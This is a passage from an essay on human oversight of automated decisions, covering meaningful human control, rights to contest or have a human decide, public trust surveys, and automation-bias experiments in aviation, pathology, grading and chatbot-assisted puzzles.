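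A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons, so that its behaviour would change if the reasons or facts changed. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It gave good results by detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

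A fraud detector would fail in the same way if it flagged claimants for moving house often because many past fraudsters had done so. It might do well in tests, but it would flag an honest claimant who had moved three times and miss a dishonest one who had never moved.

The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others can legitimately hold her responsible for those effects. She doesn't have to be in control at the moment of harm. A drunk driver may be incapable of driving safely, but her responsibility for a crash traces back to her choice to drink when she knew she would be driving.

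Tracing can fail even if everyone means well. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that its use is the commander's concern. The commander accepts responsibility for its use but, lacking training, overestimates what it can do. Nobody both understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for its use. A benefits office could have the same problem if the software company knew where the program failed but the caseworker who signed the decisions did not.

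Neither condition requires a person to approve each output. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that people can also exercise control in advance. For example, planners could give automated cars separate lanes if the cars can't deal safely with cyclists. They therefore reject the view of some critics of autonomous weapons that a human operator must decide on every attack shortly before it happens. An operator's presence is also not enough if her whole task is to press a button when a light comes on.

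Someone still has to decide whose reasons are relevant and how reliably the system must respond to them, and people will disagree about both. Control also doesn't guarantee good results. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon that can't comply with the laws of war has meaningful control over it, which is why she is clearly to blame for the attack.

### A chance to contest the decision

A claimant who has lost her benefit may care more about getting it back than about who is to blame. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue for an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, in addition to rules that govern whole systems. This right is useful only if the claimant knows about the decision and the reasons for it, and if someone with the power to change it considers her reply.

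A plan in Nevada shows how human review can fall short of this. *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (AUSPUBLAW, 2025) describes software that would analyse hearing transcripts and evidence from disputes over unemployment benefits and recommend a ruling, which a human referee would then sign or revise. The aim was to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. That is hardly enough time to read a transcript, so the claimant might receive reasons that no person had weighed. The referee would also find it easier to agree with the software, because the state's employment department would investigate any discrepancy between her ruling and the recommendation.

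Huq doubts that people need a human to give them reasons. Officials often act without giving any, and the designers of an algorithm have already built their reasons into it. Another program may explain an algorithm's output better than a person could. But the designers' reasons explain only why the software applies a certain rule. To contest a refusal, a claimant needs to know how the rule applied to her, for example which month's income put her over the limit. Software can often show her this and recalculate the claim if the figure was wrong. She needs a person when she raises a point the designers did not foresee.

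Huq also objects that one wrong decision does not, by itself, show that the agency wronged anyone. Criminal courts convict on proof beyond reasonable doubt, so society already accepts that some convictions will be mistaken. He would therefore ask whether the system that classified Taylor was flawed, not whether it made an error in her case. But courts still hear appeals from people who say they were wrongly convicted. Likewise, if a claimant can show that the agency got her case wrong, its low error rate is no reason to leave the decision in place.

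A hearing may do some good even for people who lose. Huq cites research associated with the psychologist Tom Tyler that links being able to speak to an official with greater compliance with the law afterwards. Other researchers have recently challenged this evidence.

### Decisions that only a person should make

Some people think that a machine should not make certain decisions, even if it is accurate and allows appeals. A contributor to Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, argues that courts and other bureaucracies owe people a chance to plead their case to someone who can understand what it would be like to go to prison or lose benefits. The argument requires the person deciding to have that understanding and be able to act on it, but the Nevada referee might have it and lack the time to act on it.

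The demand has led to proposals for a right to a human decision, which Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation already grants in a limited form. Shany (2023) considers how this might become a recognised human right, as earlier rights did through moral claims, analysis of a problem and broad political support. Huq is sceptical of the moral claims. He first narrows the right to human judgement after the system has classified someone. People design every algorithm and choose its data, so a right to any human judgement at all would already be met by every automated decision.

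He then questions whether people treat each other with more dignity than machines do. In a busy welfare office or criminal court, a powerful stranger may judge someone's failings in public, in a hurry and perhaps with prejudice. Some people would rather be judged by an impersonal machine. This is a serious objection to making human decisions compulsory, but a much weaker one to a right that people can choose not to use, since anyone who prefers the machine's decision can keep it.

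Huq also suspects that the demand for a human may be little more than an aesthetic preference that the next generation won't share. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* likewise expects that the public may in time call for decisions by AI. Acting on the preference for a human can lead to worse results. In 2018, under pressure from residents, Flint, Michigan, gave up a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes and went back to human judgement, which found far fewer of them. But finding pipes doesn't involve hearing pleas for mercy, so the Flint case is little help in deciding whether a judge should hear a defendant before sending her to prison.

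Huq argues that the hope of mercy can't support a right because nobody is entitled to mercy. But a prisoner with no right to a pardon may still have a right to have her request considered by someone who can grant it.

A related complaint is that machines judge people by the group they belong to. Huq illustrates this with a laptop that shows a blue screen nine-tenths of the time. A friend who walks past and sees blue has evidence that depends on the screen's actual color. The owner, who is out, can guess "blue" and usually be right, but he would guess the same if the screen were black. Similarly, a system that accuses a claimant of fraud because people like her often commit it would accuse her even if she were innocent.

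Huq thinks linking penalties to conduct matters mainly for deterrence, since people have no reason to behave well if a penalty doesn't depend on what they do. He says deterrence is the state's interest, not the individual's. But an honest claimant also has an interest in being able to avoid a penalty by staying honest. If she can't, she has a good complaint, though it applies equally to a caseworker who relies on the same statistics as an automated system. It therefore supports a right to be judged on evidence about oneself, whether a person or a machine assesses it.

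### The case against human reviewers

Human decisions can depend heavily on who makes them. Huq's main example is the US federal sentencing guidelines, which worked like a simple algorithm until the Supreme Court made them non-binding in 2005. Differences between judges then grew sharply. One study he quotes found that they had doubled, and that a defendant who happened to get a harsh judge could receive a sentence six months longer. Some studies also found larger racial disparities. Huq adds that an agency can correct a biased program centrally but would have to change its officials' habits one by one.

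Huq concedes that differences between judges are not necessarily errors, because deciding which differences are unwarranted requires a view of what punishment is for. But he doubts that judges were using their freedom to fit sentences more closely to offenders. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) reject the general inference that machines would decide better because people are flawed. They argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations, which a comparison of error rates would miss.

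Software can also hide human inconsistency without removing it. A diagnosis of myeloma requires that at least 10% of the cells in the marrow be abnormal plasma cells. Gitau reports that experts disagree about borderline cells often enough to change some diagnoses. A program that learns from one expert's labels learns that expert's version of the standard. If it learns from a majority vote, it loses the information that a cell was borderline. Either way, it may give a patient the same answer every time, where two pathologists would have disagreed and perhaps ordered another test. Every patient is also exposed to any mistake in the program until somebody corrects it.

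Review also takes time and money. Huq quotes Judge Henry Friendly's observation that at some point the cost of an additional safeguard substantially outweighs its benefit to individuals. In Nevada, a referee with 36 hours a week for rulings could issue 12 at three hours each, or 432 at five minutes each. Claimants waiting for money have good reason to want the faster process.

An office can avoid much of this delay by letting software approve claims immediately and having people review only the refusals. Reviewers will then miss wrongly approved claims, but claimants whom the software approves won't have to wait. To reduce the reviewing further, the office could review only the refusals that claimants contest. But Huq worries that the people who appeal are not the ones with the best grounds, so the office should also review a sample of uncontested refusals. It should also weigh any saving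 against the errors that go uncorrected, most of which harm claimants.

Another objection is that a reviewer can make a bad system more acceptable without making it better. According to In-Mind, there is strong evidence that people are more willing to adopt AI when a human is involved, but limited evidence that the human reduces the risks. Patients at BetterTogether may trust DocBot's plans more because a doctor approves them, even if she can't explain them and has no authority to change them. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) calls this kind of review "procedural theater". On this view, AutoMedica at least doesn't mislead its patients.

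The objection is a good one, but only against reviewers who can't do what the public thinks they do. A hospital could help patients judge whether its doctors can by publishing how long they spend on each plan, what they may change and how often they change it. Even then, a low rate of changes could mean either that the plans are good or that the doctors approve everything. Crootof and colleagues want policymakers to regulate the whole arrangement of people and machines instead of carelessly adding a person to it.

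### When one purpose is met and another is not

Human review can give people a way to contest decisions without making those decisions more accurate overall. Suppose a benefits office refuses 1,000 claims, 50 of them wrongly, and an appeals panel hears 100 of the claimants. The panel reverses 10 wrong refusals and 10 correct ones, so 50 decisions are still wrong. But 100 people have put their case to someone who could change the outcome, and 10 of them have recovered money that the office owed them. The office has also paid 10 people who did not qualify, and the error rate doesn't show whether the hearings were worth that cost.

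The reverse is also possible. Suppose instead that the office splits each file among several anonymous checkers, each of whom verifies one figure. They correct 30 of the wrong refusals and turn 5 correct ones into mistakes, which leaves 25 wrong decisions. Accuracy improves, but no checker has seen a whole file. The 20 claimants who are still wrongly refused can't find anyone to explain why, and no one in the office has the understanding that the tracing condition requires.

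Different people can serve these purposes at different times. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, concludes that the right to a human decision has failed on every count, from accuracy to dignity, and calls for human involvement before, after and above the loop. Huq would replace it with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which would let people challenge badly designed software in court. This right would do little for someone like Catherine Taylor if the software that refused her was well calibrated and only her record was wrong.

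## Whether the public trusts automated systems too much

The usual warning against over-trust assumes that people trust automated systems more than the systems' reliability warrants. To test this, researchers need to measure how much people trust a system, how much they rely on it, and how often it is right, all for the same task. Pollsters have often measured trust and occasionally reliance, but hardly ever reliability, so the best evidence comes from a few experiments in which the researchers knew the correct answers.

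### What pollsters asked, and whom

The largest survey comes from the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed 48,340 adults in 47 countries online between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. Each respondent was asked how willing they were to trust one of four things: AI in general, generative AI (which produces text or images on request), AI that informs doctors' decisions, or AI that informs hiring and promotion. Overall, 46% were willing, 35% were unwilling and 19% were neither. The University of Melbourne's press release, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, puts the share "unwilling to trust AI" at more than half, which is true only if the 19% are counted as unwilling.

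Gillespie and colleagues treat trust as a willingness to rely on a system's output or share information with it, so the 46% doesn't measure how accurate people think AI is. In the same survey, 65% of people had faith in AI's technical ability to give accurate and helpful output, but only 52% thought it safe and ethical. A woman who believes a chatbot's medical answers but won't upload her medical records could reasonably say she is unwilling to trust it.

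On 4 December 2025, YouGov asked 1,287 US adults how much they trusted AI to make recommendations or provide information. Only 5% trusted it "a lot" and 26% "somewhat", while 41% distrusted it. Four days later, in a separate poll of 1,187 Americans, 18% trusted AI systems to make decisions or take actions and 53% did not.

Answers also depend on what pollsters tell people about the system. Gillespie's team found that healthcare was the most trusted use of AI in 42 of the 47 countries surveyed, and 52% of all respondents were willing to trust it. In YouGov's poll, 23% of Americans trusted AI in health and personal care, and 46% distrusted it. Some of this gap probably reflects differences between countries. But Gillespie's team had also told respondents that the system was used to improve diagnosis and inform doctors' own decisions, so many people may have been expressing trust in the doctor.

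Some well-known surveys measure hopes and fears instead of trust. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults conducted from 17 to 23 February 2026, found that 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes an Ipsos poll of 23,216 adults in 30 countries, conducted in March and April 2025. In that poll, 59% thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, and 52% said the products made them nervous. Someone may be nervous about AI because she expects it to be accurate enough to take her job. The Stanford report also reprints workplace figures from Gillespie's survey, so its chapter on public opinion does not independently confirm them.

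Trust has fallen in some places as use has grown. In 17 countries that Gillespie's team had also surveyed in late 2022, the share of people willing to rely on AI systems fell from 52% to 43%. In Japan it fell from 43% to 21%. The team suggests that people became more realistic about AI as they used it more and learned its limits. That may be right, but ChatGPT appeared between the two surveys, so respondents may have had different products in mind. The fall in trust is an improvement only if trust was too high before.

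Politics also seems to affect stated trust. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes a survey of 5,154 US adults conducted between 5 July and 1 August 2026. Overall, 46% had confidence in AI to act in the public interest, about the same as in late 2024. But since then, confidence had fallen from 56% to 44% among Democrats and risen from 45% to 56% among Republicans. Both groups could use the same products, so changes in product quality can hardly explain these opposite shifts.

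### Why people rely on systems they say they distrust

Americans use AI much more than their stated trust would suggest. In Pew's survey, about half of adults used chatbots and six in ten read the AI summaries that appear above search results. Adults under 30 were more likely than older adults to expect harm from AI, even though they use it more. A Rutgers survey found that 72% of respondents had used at least one major AI tool. That figure is higher than Pew's partly because it covers more than chatbots, and perhaps because Rutgers used a non-random online sample.

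The most alarming figures on reliance come from the part of Gillespie's survey about work, so they describe employees' use of AI at work rather than the whole public's use. Of the employees who answered, 66% had relied on AI output without evaluating it (42% at least sometimes and 24% rarely), and 56% had made mistakes in their work because of AI (31% at least sometimes and 25% rarely). Both totals include everyone who did not answer "never", so an employee who once pasted an unchecked sentence into an email would count towards the 66%.

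The same survey also measured how often employees engaged critically with AI, for example by verifying its output before using it. About half said they did so most of the time or always, and for each kind of critical engagement no more than 7% said "never". So most employees check some outputs and not others. The checking rule recommends this, provided that they check the outputs with the highest stakes or the greatest chance of error, but the survey can't show whether they do.

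The 56% who had made mistakes would also have made some without AI, and nobody counted those. Asked about the overall effect, 58% of employees in organisations that use AI said it had improved the quality or accuracy of work and decisions, and 10% said it had reduced them. Employees may judge their own work too favourably, but they may also have under-reported their unchecked use of AI, as Gillespie and colleagues acknowledge.

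Some students relied on AI output without evaluating it even though they did not say they trusted it, so students did not simply divide into trusting ones who left AI unchecked and wary ones who avoided it. Of the 2,499 students in the survey, 53% trusted AI tools for their studies. About 92% used them, and 76% of those users had relied on output without evaluating it, which comes to 70% of all students. Even if this 70% included every student who trusted the tools, another 17% of students relied on unchecked output without saying that they trusted it.

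Students were also more likely than employees to leave output unchecked (76% against 66%), though the two groups trusted AI about equally, so something other than trust must account for the difference. Students may have less to lose from a mistake, less time to check, or less ability to recognise errors. Across the whole survey, trust and frequency of use had a correlation of 0.48, so trust statistically accounts for less than a quarter of the variation in use.

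Workplace pressure is part of the explanation. In the Rutgers survey, 31% of employed adults said their job required them to use AI. Almost half of the employees in Gillespie's survey worried about being left behind if they didn't use it. Employees who felt more strain at work also reported more careless use. Someone with ten reports due by five o'clock may doubt the software's summaries and use them anyway.

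People may also distrust AI for reasons that checking its answers can't address. About seven in ten Americans in Pew's survey expected AI to make their personal information less secure. That worry is a reason to keep a tax return from a chatbot, but not to check the chatbot's answer about a recipe. Others don't know they are dealing with AI. More than a third of the people Gillespie's team asked did not know that social media, facial recognition and virtual assistants use it. People can therefore say they have little trust in AI and still use it without checking, and neither shows that they overestimate how often it is right.

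### Following a robot that had already failed

In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Robinette and colleagues had a robot guide each participant to a meeting room. It guided half of them badly. While participants were in the room, the researchers set off a fire alarm and filled the corridor outside with artificial smoke. The robot then directed them towards an exit they had not used, though they could have left the way they had come in. All 26 participants followed the robot, including those it had guided badly minutes earlier.

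The researchers then tried more obvious failures with smaller groups. Even when the robot pointed towards a dark room with no visible exit, most people did not leave by the door they had come in by.

This is stronger evidence than a poll, because the participants believed they had to act and had a safe alternative. But the experiment measured reliance, and people may have relied on the robot for different reasons. Some may have assumed that a robot built for emergencies knew of an exit they didn't, however well it had performed as an ordinary guide. Others may have guessed that a university would not put its volunteers in real danger. The experiment shows that a visible failure does not always reduce reliance. With 26 people and one robot, it can't show how common over-trust is, or whether people would comply as readily with a chatbot at home.

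### Users' beliefs compared with the accuracy of the same answers

A poll of how many people trust a system can't show whether they trust it too much, even if researchers know how accurate the system is, because the poll measures a share of people and accuracy is a share of answers. Suppose an assistant answers 80% of questions correctly and 46% of people say they trust it. Everyone might expect it to be right 80% of the time, with the 46% finding that good enough and the rest wanting better. Everyone's expectations would then match its accuracy. But the poll could give the same result if the 46% expected it to be right every time and the rest expected it to be right half the time, and then everyone's expectations would be wrong.

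Comparing trust with reliability directly requires asking people how likely particular answers are to be correct, then checking those same answers. Steyvers and colleagues did this for large language models, the systems behind chatbots, in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025). Participants read a model's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions, along with its explanations, and judged how likely each answer was to be right. They overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the models' default explanations.

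Participants trusted the model too much on average, and they were also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones than the model's internal confidence was. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's confidence, participants overtrusted the model less and became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

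This is good evidence of over-trust, but it has limits. The questions resembled exam questions, and participants had to judge answers in subjects they might know little about. The size of the gap also depends on the choice of questions. If a test contains many questions that the model gets wrong, people who expect its usual performance will look too trusting. If newer models make fewer errors and people's expectations stay the same, the gap will shrink even though people have not become better judges.

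Later work found a similar gap in people's judgements of their own results. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None the Wiser* (2026), Fernandes and colleagues gave 246 people 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test and let them use ChatGPT. Participants scored about three points higher than a comparison population, but overestimated their scores by about four points. Those who knew more about AI judged their performance less accurately. ChatGPT seems to have helped the participants, so they had good reason to use it, but they could easily have submitted wrong answers that they thought were right.

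Researchers have usually measured the accuracy of the systems the public uses every day separately from how much people believe them. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters assessed more than 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers and major accuracy problems in 20%. The 45% figure includes faults such as missing or misleading sources, so it is not an error rate. The broadcasters also have an interest in how AI companies use their journalism, and the companies have since replaced many of the models.

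The BBC separately reported that just over a third of UK adults, and almost half of those under 35, trusted AI to produce accurate summaries of information. These figures are more comparable to the 20% than a general poll about AI would be, since both concern accuracy. But the adults did not judge the answers that the journalists marked, and nobody asked them how many errors they expected. The third who trusted the assistants trusted them too much if "accurate" means almost always free of major errors, but if it means accurate most of the time, many of the other two-thirds trusted them too little.

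With health questions, even the meaning of reliability is open to dispute. Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Language models given the same descriptions directly named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted those models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and did no better than people who used their usual sources of information. The models dated from 2024, so current ones may do better.

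A model was right about 95% of the time when it received a complete description, but a patient has to decide what to mention and then interpret the reply. Someone who had read the 95% figure would have trusted the model far too much for help with her own symptoms, even though the figure was true. Trust should match the model's lower success rate among people who use it at home.

### Announcing that a person is involved

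Many people accept AI in a decision more readily if a human has the final say. In the Rutgers survey, fewer than one in ten respondents would let AI make the final call without supervision on hiring, loans, college admission, parole or priority for a medical procedure. But 34% would let it assist with hiring decisions, and 26% with parole decisions, if it didn't make the final call. Between 45% and 54%, depending on the decision, did not want AI involved at all. In Gillespie's survey, nearly half of employees thought the best division for managers' decisions was 75% human and 25% AI, and only one in ten wanted AI to have the larger share.

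According to In-Mind, people assume that a human will better consider individual circumstances, show more empathy, or be easier to persuade. Even a purely symbolic human presence can make the process feel familiar, much as a picture of a credit card does when someone pays by phone.

Adding a doctor may make a fully automated hospital more acceptable, but people trust a doctor's advice less when they believe AI was involved. In *Influence of Believed AI Involvement on the Perception of Digital Medical Advice* (2024), Reis, Reis and Kunde showed 2,280 people scenarios in which patients received medical advice. The advice was identical, but some participants read that it came from a doctor, some that it came from AI, and some that it came from a doctor working with AI. Participants rated the advice from AI, with or without a doctor, as less reliable and less empathetic than the advice from a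 doctor alone, and they were less willing to follow it.

The advice never changed, so the differences in ratings came entirely from the label. People who can't judge medical advice themselves have good reason to consider who gave it, so this doesn't make the participants irrational. But it means that an organisation can change how much people trust its decisions by changing how it describes them. An experiment would have to vary the announcement of human review and the quality of that review separately to find out whether people notice when the review is only nominal.

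Trust gained in this way can do harm. A claimant who believes that a person has already considered her case may see no point in appealing, and so lose the only check that might have worked. Fewer complaints would then make the review look more successful than it is.

### Where trust is too high, too low or unmeasured

Trust is most clearly too high when people read a fluent explanation on a subject they can't judge, as they did in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues. Using AI often may not correct this. In the Rutgers survey, 82% of daily users said they understood the basics of how AI works. But when asked whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, they averaged 49% correct, compared with 48% for everyone. Guessing would score about 50% if people had to choose one answer or the other. The survey didn't test whether people can tell when AI is wrong, but the result is a reason to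 doubt that familiarity alone makes their trust better calibrated. Institutions can also be too trusting, as when English courts presume that a computer was working properly.

There is also evidence that people sometimes trust automated systems too little. The college students who ignored an aid that made half as many errors as they did would have scored better by following it. A 2024 preprint by Gaube and colleagues, which In-Mind cites, reports that under-reliance harmed human-AI collaboration in medical imaging more than over-reliance did. These cases involve particular aids whose accuracy the researchers knew, so they do not show that the half of Americans who never use chatbots would benefit from using them. In Pew's survey, six in ten of these non-users gave lack of interest as a major reason, and others cited concerns about privacy and accuracy. Whether those worried about accuracy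 are too cautious depends on what they would ask a chatbot and where they get their answers now.

The public's refusal to let AI decide on parole also doesn't show that trust is too low, because a respondent may believe that the software would predict reoffending better than a parole board and still want a person to hear the prisoner. To measure whether trust matches reliability, pollsters would have to ask respondents how accurate they think the software is, separately from whether they want it to decide.

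The largest gap in the evidence concerns the people whom automated systems make decisions about. Most surveys combine their views with those of the systems' users. None of these surveys measured how often claimants or applicants expected a particular system to be wrong about people like them and compared that with the system's actual error rate. A benefits office could do this by asking claimants how many refusals in every 100 they think are mistaken, and having independent caseworkers re-examine a random sample of a few hundred refusals.

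## Why people accept wrong outputs

When software recommends refusing a claim, a caseworker may sign the refusal even though payslips in the same file show that the claimant qualifies. This kind of mistake is usually called automation bias, which the International AI Safety Report (2026) defines as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them.

Signing the refusal is an error of commission, because the caseworker follows a wrong output. She makes an error of omission if she misses a problem, such as a forged payslip in a claim the software approved, because the software did not flag it.

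### An aid that was usually right

Much of the research on both errors builds on a flight simulator experiment. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who had a computer to monitor the aircraft with people who had only their instruments. According to Skitka's *Automation*, eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target, and pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on the map or a gauge entered its red zone. For half of them, a computer aid announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned these students that the aid could be wrong, but said the gauges and map never were. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a false instruction on another six.

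On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six false instructions (65%), although the correct readings were on the same screen. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one followed none.

These students underestimated the aid. They thought it announced about 81% of events and gave the right instruction about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94% for both. To match their trust to its reliability, they would have had to trust it more. They lacked resolution, the ability to tell when to trust the aid and when not to, and could have identified the wrong instructions by glancing at the gauges.

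The students with the aid also did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 compared with 83.68 for those without it. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events the aid handled properly and about 6 fewer on the other 12. If students behaved the same way with a worse aid, it would stop helping once it failed on about one event in five. So people who accept many of a system's errors may still do better with it than without it. But they are poor overseers of it, because the students could have kept the 11 extra correct responses without losing the 6.

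People also make errors of omission because they gradually become less vigilant when a system rarely fails. Errors of commission are more puzzling because the person has an output in front of her and a reason to look at it.

### Starting from the system's answer

A person who sees an output before making up her mind may start from it and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. When the output is a number, researchers can measure how far it pulls someone who has already made her own estimate:

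weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a pathologist estimates that 40% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, software estimates 60%, and she settles on 50%. She has moved halfway towards the software's estimate, so the weight she gives it is 0.5. This is sensible if the two estimates are independent and equally good. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people moved only about 30% of the way towards advice on average, and another study in which general practitioners moved about 54% of the way towards an AI system's estimate of cancer risk.

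Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate. In their final answers, the experts gave the AI estimate almost as much weight as their own earlier one, and their performance generally improved. But in 7% of cases, an expert who had been right alone changed to a wrong answer after seeing wrong advice. Earlier studies in other medical specialties had found rates of 6% to 11%.

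The experts all worked alone first, and no comparison group made the estimates twice without AI. Some experts might have changed a correct answer on a second look anyway, so the 7% may overstate the advice's effect. Averaging is not necessarily a bias, but it becomes harmful when people give bad advice the same weight as good advice. If the pathologist's 40% is correct and the software's estimate is 90%, averaging the two moves her to 65%.

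### What it costs to disagree

Rejecting an output often takes more work than accepting it and moving on to the next case. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested the effect of this extra work on 2,784 people in the United States. The participants checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. Some participants had to supply the right figure whenever they flagged one as wrong. This requirement led them to make fewer corrections and accept more wrong figures.

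Both groups had the same tables and the same errors to find, but the penalty for reporting an error differed. A caseworker who has to justify every override in writing faces a similar penalty, as would the Nevada referee whose department planned to investigate any departure from the software's recommendation.

Beck and colleagues also offered some participants a bonus for accuracy, but it had no consistent effect. If people accepted wrong figures only because they had too little incentive to check them, a bonus should have helped, unless it was too small to matter.

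The best predictor of performance was a person's attitude towards AI, measured a week earlier in what looked like an unrelated survey. Sceptics found more errors and were more accurate overall. But attitudes were not randomly assigned, so sceptics may have done better because they are also more careful in other ways. Scepticism also helps less when a system is almost always right.

### Whose mistake it appears to be

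In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested whether professionals defer to a machine more than to a colleague. They showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a student's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and others that an AI system had. They also received a list showing which of the five answers were correct. In one version the mark was too harsh, because four answers were correct and the work deserved 8. In the other it was too lenient, because only one answer was correct and the work deserved 2. The teachers then gave their own mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the deserved mark, which they called the grading fairness gap.

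When the mark was too harsh, the gap was 22% larger under the AI label, after adjusting for differences between teachers. That is 0.30 points more than the gap of 1.39 points under the human label; the unadjusted difference is 0.20 points. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no statistically significant difference, but that estimate is imprecise. It is compatible with a gap anywhere from 0.63 points smaller to 0.41 points larger under the AI label. A joint analysis provides better evidence for the contrast, because it found that the label's effect differed significantly between the harsh and lenient versions.

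Most of the error that teachers left uncorrected under the AI label would have remained under a colleague's name too. The original mark was three points too low, and teachers who thought a colleague had given it were still 1.39 points off on average, even with the correct answers listed for them. But the additional error under the AI label affects students whose work deserved a higher mark, and a student who sees only the final mark cannot tell that a teacher deferred to software.

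Only harsh marks benefited from the AI label. Megalokonomou's explanation, given to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, is that people read strictness in an AI system as competence. In the experiment, teachers' ratings of the grader's ability statistically accounted for about 73% of the label's effect on harsh marks. But the teachers rated the grader only after giving their own marks, so they may have been justifying a choice they had already made. Goulas and colleagues also report that teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both versions, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they deferred to the AI because they thought it more able.

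Shared responsibility may matter as much as authority. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) compares the effect of a computer aid to social loafing, the tendency to try less hard in a group than alone. In Skitka's simulator, students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds. In a later experiment with 144 students, she added a second crew member who was also supposed to monitor the instruments. Pairs made about as many errors as students working alone. Loafing could explain this, but the co-pilots also had multiplication problems to do, so they may have been busy.

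### Finding reasons to approve

People may accept an odd output because they assume there is a reason for it. A caseworker who sees a refusal next to adequate payslips may suppose that the software knows about some other income. Beck and colleagues list this among the possible causes of over-reliance, but did not test it. They suggest that people expect a suggestion to follow some logic, even when the error behind it is random. This assumption is sometimes reasonable, because the software may have data that the caseworker lacks. In the flight simulator experiment, students did not have this justification, because the researchers had told them that the gauges were always right.

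Professional pilots can also act on less evidence than they think they need. Aviation Today describes simulated flights in which a warning system gave a false engine fire message. The researchers had reminded the pilots of five other signs of a fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine, but they said in a questionnaire afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that, without other signs, leaving the engine running would be safer.

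Some pilots may wrongly believe they checked. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots describing their decisions after simulated flights were likely to "remember" expected signs that had not been there. An overseer's sincere statement that she compared an output with the evidence is therefore weak proof that she did.

Written output can also change the standard by which a person judges it. The International AI Safety Report describes a study in which people who wrote with a chatbot's help moved towards the opinions it suggested, both in the text and in their own views. Someone whose opinion has moved this way will find less to correct in the output.

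### Wrong answers to reasoning puzzles

In the preprint *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) report three experiments with 1,372 participants, who tried to solve seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could ask a chatbot for the answer. The researchers had instructed it to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time.

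When participants consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they adopted its answer 73.2% of the time. They rejected it and answered correctly 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but gave another wrong answer 7.1% of the time. Shaw and Nave call adopting such answers with little scrutiny "cognitive surrender".

The 73.2% covers only the puzzles for which participants consulted the chatbot, just over half of them in the first experiment. The people who consulted it may have been the ones who were stuck. The chatbot's wrong answer was also the one people tend to reach unaided, so some participants who "accepted" it would have given it anyway.

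A comparison with people who had no chatbot avoids these problems. In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Participants with access to it solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. Wrong answers therefore lowered the solution rate by about 14 percentage points, and right answers raised it by about 25. As in the flight simulator, people did better on average with the aid than without it, even though the chatbot was wrong about half the time. Participants with the chatbot were also more confident than those without it (77% against 65%), and their confidence did not fall significantly as they faced more wrong answers.

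In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right. These participants rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers (92.2% against 87.6%), so they became better at telling right from wrong, not just more suspicious. But they still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Because they received both money and feedback, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. A bonus alone did little in Beck and colleagues' experiment, so feedback may explain most of the improvement, but the two tasks are too different to be sure.

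### People who reject good advice

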